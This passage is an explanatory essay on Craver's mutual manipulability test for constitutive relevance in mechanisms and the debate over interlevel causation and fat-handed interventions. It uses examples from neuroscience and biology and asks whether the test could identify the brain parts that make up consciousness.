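# The mutual manipulability test for parts of a mechanism, and whether it can find the parts of the brain that make up consciousness

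## Mechanisms, their parts and the idea of an intervention

The mutual manipulability test is a proposal in the philosophy of science for telling which parts of a thing belong to the mechanism behind something that the thing does. The philosopher Carl Craver published it in 2007, with neuroscience in mind, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. In the brain, neurons send brief electrical pulses (action potentials, or spikes), blood vessels bring them oxygen and glucose, and glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, insulate nerve fibres and perform many maintenance tasks. Such a test would be useful for telling which of these make up consciousness and which only keep the tissue working. The answer would also bear on what an artificial system could leave out and still be conscious.

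Many people would pick neurons' spikes as the parts of the brain that make up consciousness. *Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness* (2026) defends roughly that view, claiming that trains of action potentials are necessary for awareness and determine what it is an awareness of. But something can be necessary for consciousness without being part of it. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, list other necessary conditions for experience, including a beating heart, oxygenated blood and activity in certain nuclei of the brainstem, and nobody considers the heart a part of consciousness. Determining the content of experience is better evidence of being a part, but the retina also does a lot to determine what a person sees, and researchers usually treat it as a source of input. The number of neurons in a region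 isn't a good guide either. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet Tononi and Koch note that people who lose nearly all of their cerebellum slur their speech and walk unsteadily but do not complain of being any less conscious.

### Mechanisms, components and levels

Philosophers have offered many definitions of a mechanism, and most now accept a minimal one. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for that phenomenon. A mechanism need not be a machine, serve a purpose or work the same way every time, so the greenhouse effect counts as one.

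The roundworm *C. elegans* is a handier example. It is about a millimetre long, and biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections. It backs away when touched on the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich trace this process in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). Two touch-sensitive neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the push into an electrical signal. Chemicals such as glutamate carry the signal from cell to cell, through networks of other neurons, to the motor neurons. These drive the muscles that move the worm backwards.

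The phenomenon is what the mechanism does as a whole, here the worm's backing away from the touch, and philosophers write it as Ψ (psi). A component is a working part of the mechanism, such as the ALML neuron, and its activity, here firing a spike, is written as Φ (phi). Constitutive relevance is the relation between the phenomenon and the parts and activities that make up its mechanism. A part whose activity stands in that relation is a constituent. Many parts of the worm are not constituents. Its reproductive organs, for example, are inside the worm just as ALML is, but they presumably contribute nothing to the retreat.

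What a mechanism does depends on how its parts are organised, as well as on which parts it has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mechanistic explanation contrasts a sandpile with a mantel clock. Swapping two grains doesn't change the pile's weight, but swapping two parts of the clock will probably stop it.

A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. Philosophers sometimes call this Glennan's Law, after Stuart Glennan, although the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had made the point in 1971. Craver and colleagues say that there is no mechanism of the worm, or of its central nervous system. There is a mechanism for backing away from a touch and another for laying eggs, and the two may share only some of their parts. Even a stopped clock has parts only in a derivative sense, because people identify them by thinking of the clock running and working out which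 pieces matter to that. The question of whether a neuron "is part of the mechanism" is therefore incomplete until we say which phenomenon the mechanism is for. The boundaries of a mechanism also need not match those of any object. A river wears away its bank by a mechanism, for example, but no single object does the eroding.

The same relation defines levels. A constituent's activity is one level below the phenomenon it helps to make up. ALML's spike is a component of the worm's retreat, but it is also a phenomenon with its own components, the opening of channels in the cell's membrane and the flow of charged particles through them. Levels are therefore defined only within a particular mechanism. The spike is a level below the retreat, but no single level contains all spikes or all molecules. Components of very different sizes can work at the same level, so size does not determine level,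 except that a part cannot take up more room than its whole.

### Earlier causes and inner workings

A biologist could explain the worm's retreat by describing how worms evolved the reflex and how the circuit grew in this one, or by describing what goes on inside the worm while it reverses. Wesley Salmon, whose 1984 book shaped much of the later work on mechanisms, called an explanation by earlier causes *etiological* and an explanation by what makes up the event *constitutive*. For example, a balloon over a heater swells because the air inside got warmer, which is an etiological explanation. It also swells because the air molecules move faster and hit the rubber harder, which is a constitutive one. Salmon said little about constitutive explanation, and Craver set out to fill that gap.

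Both kinds of explanation need a way to exclude what is irrelevant. Many things that happened before the worm moved had no influence on its movement, and some of what happens inside the worm as it moves is not part of the movement either. Correlation is a poor way to tell what is relevant in both cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and that although blood flow in the brain rises while a person works on a mental task, this alone does not make the blood part of the explanation of how the person does the task.

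The two relations also seem to differ in kind. A cause and its effect are separate events, whereas ALML's spike is part of the process it helps to explain. Baumgartner and Gebharter report in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that most mechanists therefore think constitutive relevance is not causation. Bert Leuridan disagrees, arguing that constitutive relevance is causation in both directions according to the theory of causation most mechanists accept.

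### Making a difference, and doing it cleanly

That theory is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. Craver borrowed its idea of an experiment for his test. Interventionism starts from variables, which are things that can take one of several values, such as whether a storm comes (yes or no), the reading on a barometer or the firing rate of a neuron. One variable makes a difference to a second if changing the first would change the second, or at least its probability, while everything else that influences the second stays the same.

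The barometer shows why the word "changing" has to do so much work. A low reading goes with storms because low air pressure causes both. Anyone who *sees* a low reading should expect bad weather. Anyone who *makes* the reading low, by pushing the needle down with a finger, learns nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the contrast, in which "do" marks a value that somebody or something has imposed:

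P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The finger has cut the needle off from the air pressure, so the needle no longer carries any news about it.

Not every way of moving the needle tests whether barometers cause storms, however. Suppose the person moving the needle checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match. The reading and the storm will still go together, and an observer might wrongly conclude that barometers cause storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds a medical case. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because being given a pill raises their hopes. The doctor changed whether they swallowed the drug, but their raised hopes sped up their recovery, not the drug itself.

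Woodward's definition shuts out both mistakes. Call the manipulation *I*, the variable it targets *X*, and the possible effect *Y*. Then *I* is an ideal intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if:

- *I* alone sets the value of *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* have no say;
- *I* does not cause *Y* by a route that misses *X* (the pill fails here);
- nothing that causes *I* also affects *Y* by a route that misses *X* (the finger that follows the air pressure fails here);
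- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from *X* to *Y*.

*X* then causes *Y* if some possible intervention of this sort on *X* would change *Y* while the variables off the path are held fixed. The size of the effect is the difference in *Y* between an intervention that sets *X* to one value and an intervention that sets it to another, against the same background.

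An act can be an ideal intervention only with respect to a particular variable *Y*. Giving a patient a pill may be an ideal intervention with respect to how much of the drug is in the patient's blood, but not with respect to whether the patient recovers.

Critics have complained that the definition is circular because it explains causation in terms of causation. It is circular in that sense, and Woodward does not claim to reduce causation to anything else. He replies that checking the conditions never requires knowing whether *X* causes *Y*, the question the experiment is meant to answer. That seems enough for a guide to experiments. An intervention also does not have to be something people can carry out. The moon's pull causes the tides even though nobody can adjust the moon, because there is a coherent answer to what would happen if the pull changed.

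Difference-makers are common, and some are more specific than others. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, illustrates this with a radio. Cutting the power to the house silences the music, but it also stops the fridge and the lights. The radio's own switch is more specific. The volume knob is more specific still, because each position corresponds to a different loudness. Oxygen looks a lot like the house's power supply, but specificity comes in degrees, and something with little of it can still be part of the mechanism.

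### Supervenience

Interventions also have to take account of another dependence between wholes and parts, called supervenience. A set of properties A *supervenes* on a set B when, in the slogan of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Two tables cannot differ in how solid they are unless they also differ in their atoms. The dependence usually runs one way, since a table's atoms can shift a little without changing how solid it is. Similarly, the worm cannot back away faster unless something changes in its muscles, neurons or other parts, but a few ions could take another path without altering the retreat. Baumgartner and Gebharter count this dependence among the undisputed features of constitutive relevance.

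A thing's properties may supervene on facts outside the thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on supervenience gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes printed on the bill supervene on the ink, but whether it is a real dollar does not, because that also depends on who printed it.

Supervenience is too weak to pick out constituents by itself. If a table's solidity supervenes on its atoms, it also supervenes on its atoms together with the colour of the carpet, since any difference in solidity requires a difference somewhere in that larger collection. Supervenience therefore doesn't exclude the carpet's colour, even though the colour plays no part in making the table solid.

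### Neural correlates of consciousness

Neuroscientists had the same trouble saying what they were looking for in the brain. They usually call it the neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Koch et al., 2016) defines it as the "minimum neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious experience". The philosopher David Chalmers had worked through the reasons for a definition of this form some years earlier.

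Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, argues that an NCC should be sufficient for the conscious state but need not be necessary, because two different systems in the brain might each be enough for pain. Sufficiency alone is too broad a criterion, since the state of the entire brain is sufficient for pain, and so is the true correlate plus any neighbouring tissue. The definition therefore includes the word "minimum", which limits the NCC to what remains after removing everything the conscious state can do without. The word "correlate" is rather too weak for this relation. Mckilliam points out that his watch reading five o'clock may correlate with the pub's opening, but turning the watch forward would not get him a drink sooner.

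The definition also leaves open which conscious state is in question, and the answer changes what counts as a correlate. A person stops being conscious at all under deep anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep, whereas only the contents of their consciousness change when they stop seeing a red patch and see a green one. Chalmers treats being conscious and being conscious of something in particular as separate targets, and adds overall conditions such as dreaming or ordinary wakefulness. For contents, he requires that what the neurons represent match what the person experiences, not just that brain states match experiences. By Glennan's Law these targets are different phenomena, so they may not have the same mechanism. An experiment that compares seeing red with seeing green in people who are awake throughout holds fixed whatever keeps them awake, so it cannot reveal what that is.

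According to Mckilliam, Koch and colleagues propose that the correlate of being conscious at all is the sum of the correlates of every particular content a person could experience. He is not persuaded, because if no single brain region is enough for an experience, it is unclear why a group of them would be. The fusiform face area, for example, is closely tied to the experience of faces, but no one expects it to produce that experience by itself in a Petri dish.

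The Petri dish example shows that the short definition leaves out another condition. Chalmers accepts that hardly anyone thinks a correlate would produce experience if it were cut out of the brain and kept active in a jar. He therefore separates the *total* NCC, which includes everything physically required, from the *core* NCC, which is what researchers are looking for. The rest of the total NCC consists of background conditions, which the conscious state needs but which don't count as part of its correlate. An NCC is then sufficient only while the background stays in place, and someone has to decide beforehand what belongs to the background. Most people would readily include oxygen, but the brainstem nuclei that keep a person awake are harder to classify, and the definition gives no rule for deciding.

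## How the mutual manipulability test works

Craver's test is a rule for such cases. His 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*, is about what separates good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. Part of his answer is that a good explanation covers all the relevant components and nothing else. To tell which components are relevant, Craver looked to what neuroscientists already do. When they suspect that a part of an animal's brain matters to a behavior, they interfere with the part and watch the animal. They also get the animal to perform the behavior and watch the part. Craver counted a part as a component if it passes both checks, and his test is a more exact version of that practice.

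### The conditions

Suppose a system S, such as the worm, does Ψ, and something in it, X, such as the ALML neuron, does Φ. As Craver and colleagues restate the test, three conditions are together enough to establish that Φ is constitutively relevant to Ψ:

- X is a part of S;
- in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to Φ changes Ψ;
- in those same conditions, some change to Ψ changes Φ.

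Craver put the two conditions about change in terms of ideal interventions and labelled them CR1 and CR2:

CR1: if an ideal intervention sets Φ to the value φ₁, then Ψ takes the value f(φ₁)

CR2: if an ideal intervention sets Ψ to the value ψ₁, then Φ takes the value g(ψ₁)

CR1 is the bottom-up condition. If an experimenter fixes how fast ALML fires, the worm's movement should depend on that rate, according to some rule f. CR2 is the top-down condition. If she fixes what the worm does, ALML's firing should depend on that, according to some rule g. Neither rule can be constant, because if the worm moved the same way at every firing rate, the rate would make no difference.

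CR1 requires only that *some* change in the part makes a difference to the behavior. If silencing ALML stopped the worm from backing away, the neuron could still meet CR1 even if making it fire slightly faster left the retreat unchanged. The phrase about relevant conditions limits the circumstances in which an experimenter can look for such a change. Someone who wants to know how a worm backs away from a touch is asking about a live worm in ordinary surroundings, so it doesn't matter what would happen to a frozen one.

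Craver reworded Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention to suit parts and wholes. Philosophers disagree about whether the rewording changes anything. Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* that it does, because Craver's version does not require an intervention on a whole to leave the part alone. Baumgartner and Gebharter, relying on a comparison by Leuridan, hold that anything that meets Craver's definition also meets Woodward's. The disagreement matters because critics argue that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its own part, which would mean that nothing could satisfy CR2.

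### The experiments behind the conditions

Craver had three kinds of experiment in mind. In an *interference* experiment, researchers destroy or inhibit a part and observe the effect on the phenomenon. For example, they might kill the ALML neuron, tap the worm's head and find that it no longer backs away. In a *stimulation* experiment, they stimulate the part, for instance by passing current into ALML, and see whether the worm reverses without a touch. Both are bottom-up experiments and bear on CR1. In an *activation* experiment, which is top-down and bears on CR2, researchers tap the worm's head and record from ALML while the worm reverses. Craver set aside a fourth kind, in which researchers suppress what the whole system does and look for changes in its parts, because neuroscientists rarely do it.

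Craver explained that researchers intervene on a whole system by setting up the conditions in which it regularly does the thing being studied. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the example of a mimosa, which folds its leaves when cells at their base suddenly release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. Blocking the potassium channels with a drug would be a bottom-up intervention on this movement, and touching the plant would be a top-down one. But touching the plant only starts the process, so it is debatable whether this is an intervention on the folding or only on what triggers it.

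### Rats, mazes and the hippocampus

Craver's main example is spatial memory in rodents, which he worked through in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (2002), five years before the book. The part is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that researchers have long linked to memory.

The top-down evidence goes back to 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded the electrical activity of neurons in the hippocampus while rats found their way through a maze. Certain neurons fired in bursts whenever the rat came to a particular place facing a particular way. Researchers now call these neurons place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. The fields overlap slightly and together cover the animal's surroundings, so many researchers think some or all of the hippocampus works as a map. Later researchers recorded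 from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings alone.

Here, Ψ is the rat's navigation and Φ is the firing of its place cells. Putting the rat in a maze brings about Ψ, and Φ changes as the rat moves. Craver warns that this falls far short of showing that the hippocampus helps the rat navigate, even though it seems to satisfy CR2. Some other part of the brain might steer the rat and also send signals to the hippocampus, whose cells would then fire according to the rat's position without helping it navigate.

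Richard Morris and colleagues supplied bottom-up evidence in 1982. They put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just under the surface. Intact rats soon learned where the platform was and swam to it. Rats whose hippocampus had been removed did badly at this, much worse than rats with damage only to the cortex. The rats without a hippocampus could still swim to a platform they could see, so they had not simply lost the ability to swim or the wish to get out of the water.

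The hippocampus fits Craver's pattern because it changes when the rat navigates, and the rat navigates badly without it. But the two experiments involved slightly different Φs. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded the firing of particular cells, whereas surgery removes those cells along with everything else in the tissue, including glia and blood vessels. Together, the results are good evidence that the hippocampus is a component of spatial memory, but weaker evidence that the firing of place cells is one.

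Genetic experiments came closer to intervening on the cells' activity. In 1996 researchers at MIT, Columbia and Caltech reported on mice in which they had deleted a single gene, which codes for part of the NMDA receptor, a molecule on neurons that responds to glutamate. They deleted it only in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Under normal conditions, the altered mice no longer showed long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connections between neurons. Many researchers think that memory depends on this increase. The altered mice also had much larger and less sharply defined place fields. In Morris's pool they swam around at random, while ordinary mice quickly learned to head straight for the platform.

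Craver worries that deleting the gene may have damaged the cells, or the organisation of the hippocampus, in ways unrelated to potentiation. He would be surer if acting on the same receptors could also *improve* memory. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues showed that it could. They bred mice that, as adults, made more of the form of the receptor usual in young mice. Potentiation in these mice resembled that of young animals, and they learned faster and remembered for longer than ordinary adults in tests of object recognition, fear learning and spatial memory. Accidental damage seldom improves performance on three different tasks. Craver thinks each kind of experiment has a weakness that the others help make up for, so researchers should judge them together.

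### When the two experiments disagree

The hippocampus passed in both directions, but a part could also fail in one direction or in both. Craver's fullest statement of the test covers all four combinations:

| | Changing the phenomenon changes the part | Changing the phenomenon does not change the part |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the part changes the phenomenon** | Constituent | Undecided |
| **Changing the part does not change the phenomenon** | Undecided | Not a constituent |

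A part belongs to the mechanism if it passes the test both ways, and doesn't if it fails both ways. The worm's reproductive organs, for example, would presumably fail both ways as parts of the mechanism for its retreat. If the results are mixed, Craver and colleagues say that the part's relevance is "indeterminate".

Craver nevertheless used the test to exclude parts that give mixed results. One of his examples is the rise in blood flow during a mental task, which brain scanners rely on. The top-down experiment succeeds because performing the task changes the blood flow. In a passage quoted by Baumgartner and Casini (2025) in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Craver still excluded the increase, because preventing it would not prevent the person from performing the task. He regarded it as a sterile effect, one that the mechanism produces but does not use.

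The heartbeat is the opposite case. Craver discussed it in connection with word-stem completion, a task in which people see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. Stopping the heart soon makes people unable to do the task, so changing the heartbeat changes the phenomenon. But Craver counted the heartbeat as a background condition, not a component. The test can exclude it only through CR2, on the assumption that completing words doesn't affect the heart.

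Most neuroscientists would want both exclusions, but they depend a good deal on how one describes the part. Craver's claim about blood concerns the *increase* in flow during a task. If Φ is blood flow in general, then stopping it would soon stop the task, and blood flow would pass the test in both directions. The heart poses a similar problem, since mental effort can raise heart rate. A defender of the test could reply that cutting off the blood supply takes us outside the conditions relevant to the explanation being sought. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that a normal blood supply is a background condition, which the test was supposed to help us decide.

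### Is passing the test necessary?

These exclusions are at the centre of a dispute about what the test amounts to logically. Let B stand for success in the bottom-up direction, T for success in the top-down direction and R for constitutive relevance. Craver's statement of 2007 comes to this:

if B and T, then R

if neither B nor T, then not R

To exclude the rise in blood flow or the heartbeat, he needs something stronger:

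if not both B and T, then not R

Together with the rule that B and T are enough for R, this makes passing in both directions necessary as well as sufficient. Baumgartner and Gebharter read the test that way and write it with "if, and only if", as do Baumgartner and Casini. Craver and colleagues reply that this misplaces the "not", because failing at least one experiment is different from failing both. They add that Craver wrote "if" or "when" and never "only if", repeatedly called his condition sufficient, and gave counterexamples to the idea that it was necessary.

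The reply is a convincing reading of Craver's sentences, though "only sufficient" isn't quite accurate either. As Baumgartner and Casini point out, if failing both experiments shows that a part is irrelevant, then every constituent must pass at least one, which is already a weak necessary condition. Their better argument is that a merely sufficient condition couldn't do what Craver wanted from the test, because a part that fails to meet it may still be a constituent. He used the test to rule out sterile effects and mere correlates, he wanted it to mark the boundaries of mechanisms, and he judged explanations by whether they included all and only the relevant components.

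However, the stronger reading has a serious problem. It excludes two parts that Craver and colleagues want to count as components, because each gives mixed results. A person has two kidneys, and either can keep the concentration of the blood plasma steady alone. Removing one therefore usually makes no difference, so a single kidney fails the bottom-up experiment, as the rise in blood flow does. A bicycle's bottom bracket is the fixed housing in which the spindle between the pedals turns. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but pedalling does not change it, so it fails the top-down experiment, as the heartbeat does. Anyone who wants to count the kidney and the bracket as components, but not the blood flow and the heartbeat, needs a reason other than the pattern of results.

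The reading a researcher chooses determines what they can conclude from an experiment. If the test is only sufficient, a part that passes in both directions is a constituent, and no other result supports a conclusion. Craver's own wording also lets a researcher exclude a part that fails in both directions. Only the reading of Baumgartner and his co-authors lets a researcher exclude a part after one failure. The exclusions matter most to someone who wants to know what an artificial system could leave out and still be conscious, and many of the disputed parts of the brain are likely to pass in one direction and fail in the other.

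Even on the strongest reading, it is hard to establish that a part fails the test. CR1 requires that *some* possible intervention on the part changes the phenomenon. A null result in one experiment shows only that one change, of one size, made no difference in those animals. To show that no possible intervention would make a difference, Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that researchers must rely on induction or argue that no suitable intervention is possible.

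Couch raises a different objection in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, which helps to explain how the two readings arose. He accepts that manipulating parts and wholes gives researchers evidence of which parts are relevant, but says it does not tell us what relevance *is*. Craver and colleagues agree that Craver meant to answer the question about evidence. The kidney and the bracket don't refute the test if it is a guide to evidence, because good evidence of a thing need not turn up every time the thing is present. But then the test can't also define the boundary of a mechanism, because a definition has to fit every case.

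### What counts as being a part

The test assumes that X is a part of S. It needs this condition because many things change each other without either being a component of the other. For example, a heater warms a room and the room's warmth switches the heater off, but this is ordinary causation in both directions. In Craver's test, the parthood condition separates such feedback from constitution.

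Mechanists usually define parthood by location. According to Baumgartner and Casini, they assume that one thing is part of another if it occupies a region of space and time within the region the other occupies. Leuridan objects that this counts too many things as parts, citing endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. Some of these pairs are so dependent on each other that removing the inner organism kills both. Suppose a bacterium lives in an insect's cells, and changing what either one does changes what the other does. The bacterium then meets every condition of the test. Yet it is natural to describe the two as separate organisms that affect each other, which would make their relation causal.

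A mechanist could accept the result and call the bacterium a component. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and biologists call them parts of the cell. But by the same reasoning, a tapeworm would be a component of its host, since it grows when the host eats and weakens the host as it grows. Evidently, something can be inside a system and have feedback with it without being one of its components.

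Alternatively, S can stand for only the things involved in Ψ. The tapeworm then correctly counts as a part only if it belongs to the mechanism, but a researcher would have to know what belongs to the mechanism before she could apply the condition. Craver and colleagues credit Leuridan with this point too, and they dropped the parthood condition from the revised test they published in 2021. A condition about location would have excluded little in the brain anyway, since blood vessels, glia and neurons share the same few cubic millimetres of tissue.

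## Why no ideal intervention on a whole is possible

CR2, the top-down condition, requires an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to one of its parts. Woodward defined ideal interventions to say what causes are, so an experimenter who met CR2 would seem to have shown that the whole causes changes in the part. Philosophers call this supposed relation interlevel causation, and most mechanists think it doesn't exist. The main objection to Craver's test is that CR2 either requires interlevel causation or cannot be met.

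### Why a whole does not cause changes in its parts

The usual reason for rejecting interlevel causation comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause and its effect must be distinct. He meant that they are not the same event, they do not overlap, and neither implies the other. Speaking a sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half, because speaking the first half is part of speaking the sentence. Craver and colleagues apply this to the spike of the worm's ALML neuron. The spike's rising phase causes its falling phase, but the spike does not cause its own rising phase. The rising phase does not cause the spike either, since it would then have to cause itself.

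Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, add a problem about timing. If a part acquires a property because of what the whole is doing at that moment, and the whole is doing it because the part has that property, then each has to happen before the other. Even if influence takes time to travel between levels, it would still run in both directions, whereas causation often runs in only one. For instance, the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but the length of the shadow doesn't determine the height of the sun. Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments are not decisive, because a loose enough idea of causation could include interlevel causes.

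Craver and Bechtel also explain why people talk as if wholes did affect their parts. When Hal starts a game of tennis, his muscle cells soon take up more glucose, and people naturally say that playing tennis caused the change. They split this into two claims. The first is that Hal's playing consists partly of signals passing from his nerves to his muscles, which is constitution. The second is that those signals make the muscles contract and use up stored energy, which sets off the reactions that break down glucose. This is ordinary causation between parts. Craver and Bechtel call the combination a *mechanistically mediated effect*. They treat apparent bottom-up causation the same way. When a general dies of a heart attack, her heart stops delivering oxygen and her other organs stop working, and these events constitute her death rather than causing it.

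Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, agrees that wholes do not cause their parts, but he thinks a property of a whole can still affect a property of a part. His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the spike. The voltage across a neuron's membrane affects how easily ions flow through the membrane's channels, and the flow of ions changes the voltage. The channels are parts of the membrane, yet Woodward counts both influences as causal, because experimenters can set either quantity independently of the other. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level, whatever the channels did, and measured the currents.

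Woodward turns this into a general condition, *independent fixability*, which requires that variables be able to take any combination of their values if they are to count as distinct enough to be cause and effect. The folding of a mimosa's leaf and the activity of all its cells don't meet this condition, because nobody could fold the leaf while holding every cell exactly as it is when the leaf is open.

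The membrane is also a problem for Craver's test. The voltage and the channels change each other, and the channels are parts of the membrane, so what the channels do appears to pass the test as a constituent of the voltage. Woodward thinks this result is wrong because the relation is causal.

### The argument from the mimosa

Baumgartner and Gebharter use the folding of a mimosa leaf as the main example in their 2016 argument. The release of potassium ions lowers the pressure in the cells at the base of the leaf, which makes their tissue collapse. These three changes together constitute the folding.

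The release of ions passes Craver's test only if it changes under an ideal intervention on the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter derive a contradiction from the assumption that touching the leaf, the obvious candidate, is such an intervention.

The touch must cause the folding, or it would not be an intervention on the folding at all. The folding supervenes on the ions, the pressure and the tissue, so the leaf cannot fold unless at least one of these changes. Whenever the touch changes the folding, then, it also changes some part. By Woodward's theory, that makes the touch a cause of the change in the part as well. Suppose the part is the ions. There are three ways in which the touch could cause both changes:

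touch → folding → ions

touch → ions → folding

ions ← touch → folding

In the top structure, the touch folds the leaf and the folding makes the cells release their ions. In the middle one, the touch makes the cells release their ions and the release causes the folding. Both have a causal arrow between the folding and one of its constituents, so both are wrong if constitution is not a kind of causation. The only structure left is the fork at the bottom, in which the touch affects the ions and the folding by separate routes.

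But an ideal intervention on the folding may affect the ions only through the folding. The touch affects them by a route that bypasses the folding, so it is not an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the ions. The pill that raised patients' hopes broke the same rule. Such interventions are called *fat-handed*, like a hand too thick to press one key without pressing its neighbour.

An experimenter could perhaps fold the leaf by acting on the pressure or the tissue without changing the ions. That might be an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the ions, but CR2 requires the ions to change, and any way of folding the leaf that does change them is not ideal. The same reasoning applies to the worm's retreat and the ALML neuron, and to a rat's navigation and its place cells.

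The argument relies on supervenience, the claim that constitution is not causation, and Woodward's definitions of a cause and an intervention. Supervenience looks like the safest assumption, although Gebharter (2024) singles it out for scrutiny in the related debate about whether mental states can cause anything. Weakening it would probably not save CR2. Craver and colleagues point out that the problem arises even without supervenience, because if the release of ions is part of the folding, nobody can intervene on the folding as a separate thing that might affect the release.

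Baumgartner and Gebharter present this as a problem for top-down interventions. They note that a researcher can intervene on a part without changing the whole, for example by moving a few ions while the leaf stays open. But CR1 requires a change in the part that also changes the whole. If a drug blocks the potassium channels and the leaf no longer folds, the drug has changed both the ions and the folding. If constitution is not causation, neither change can have caused the other, so the drug must be a common cause of both. Later in the paper, after revising Woodward's theory, they conclude that every intervention the test needs, in either direction, is a common cause of the whole and the part. The objection therefore seems to apply to bottom-up experiments too, although most of the debate has been about CR2.

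### No constituents, or constituents that are causes

Baumgartner and Gebharter take passing Craver's test to be necessary for being a constituent, so if nothing can pass, nothing is a constituent of anything and there are no mechanisms to discover. They consider this absurd and see it as a reason to change the test or the theory of causation behind it. Craver and colleagues take passing to be sufficient but not necessary, so the leaf could have constituents even if none of them ever passed. This is less absurd, but the test would still never identify a constituent.

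The other response is to accept that constitution is a kind of causation, as Leuridan does. He argues that if ideal interventions reveal causes, then a part and a whole that pass Craver's test in both directions must cause each other. He therefore recognises two kinds of causal relevance, one within a level and one between levels. This allows the two structures that the argument ruled out, so CR1 and CR2 can both be met. In a top-down experiment the touch can affect the ions through the folding, and in a bottom-up experiment a drug can affect the folding through the ions.

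Leuridan's reasoning is hard to fault as a reading of Woodward's 2003 theory, but its consequences are strange. The folding would cause the release of ions, the drop in pressure and the collapse of the tissue, and each of them would cause the folding. This causation would be instantaneous and would hold between things that overlap in space and time. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out how little this resembles ordinary causation.

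Ordinary causation can also run in both directions. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, the voltage and the channels affect each other, but the channels take a moment to respond, and the voltage clamp lets an experimenter hold the voltage fixed and study one direction at a time. Nobody can hold the folding fixed while leaving all the cells free to vary, so experimenters can't study the two directions in Leuridan's loops separately, as they can in ordinary causal loops.

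Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, describes the conflict as an inconsistent triad: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test and the rejection of interlevel causation cannot all be true. If a part passes the test, Woodward's theory implies that the whole and the part cause each other, which the third claim rules out. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in the opposite direction, from the rejection of interlevel causation to the conclusion that no part can pass.

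Romero keeps the ban on interlevel causation and argues that the conflict is only apparent. He treats the interventions in experiments on wholes and parts as fat-handed, so the experiments need not reveal any causation between the two. He later explained in a blog comment that he objected to one way of formalising Craver's test, not to its basic insight. A defender could keep that insight and use a weaker notion of intervention.

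### Whether one push follows two paths

He was commenting on *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post Piccinini wrote for the Brains blog in reply to a 2017 version of the argument by Baumgartner and Casini. Piccinini begins by observing that scientists manipulate wholes and parts all the time, so an argument that they can't must contain a mistake. This is too quick, because the question is whether these manipulations are *ideal* interventions. People do touch mimosas and measure what happens in the cells, but however common that experiment is, the touch may not be an ideal intervention on the folding.

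Piccinini's better point is that the two supposed routes are really one. Someone who pushes a cart full of groceries also pushes the groceries, but she pushes only once. Calling it both "the push to the cart" and "the push to the groceries" does not create two causal paths. Piccinini therefore rejects the list of three structures as incomplete. It omits a mixed path, in which the touch causes the release of ions and the release helps to constitute the folding.

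Baumgartner replied in the comments that causal modelers use "causal path" to mean an ordered list of variables, so if the folding and the release of ions are different variables, the paths to them are different too. In his view, adding a link of constitution does not help, because Woodward's theory still implies that the touch causes both, and it can do that only along one or more causal paths. The philosopher Beate Krickel, who took part in the discussion, thought it made little difference how one counts the paths, because the touch still necessarily changes two variables, neither of which causes the other.

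Baumgartner is right about the definition as Woodward wrote it in 2003. But the clause against other routes is meant to exclude rival explanations. When patients recover after taking a pill, either the drug or their hopes could have caused the recovery, and the experiment cannot show which. Craver and colleagues argue that the folding and the ions are not independent rivals of this sort, because changing one necessarily changes the other. They call this "metaphysically necessary fat-handedness" to distinguish it from the avoidable kind. If they are right, the touch violates Woodward's rule as written but does not create the confusion the rule was meant to prevent. That is a reason to revise the rule, although Piccinini, and later Craver and colleagues, preferred to redescribe the experiment as an intervention on the whole's input.

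### Rewriting the definition

Woodward had already revised his definition in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) to answer the argument that mental states cannot cause anything if they supervene on states of the brain. According to that argument, testing whether a decision moves an arm requires holding everything else fixed, including the state of the brain. But the decision cannot change while the brain stays the same, so the test can never show that the decision makes a difference. Woodward replied that the test should not hold the state of the brain fixed.

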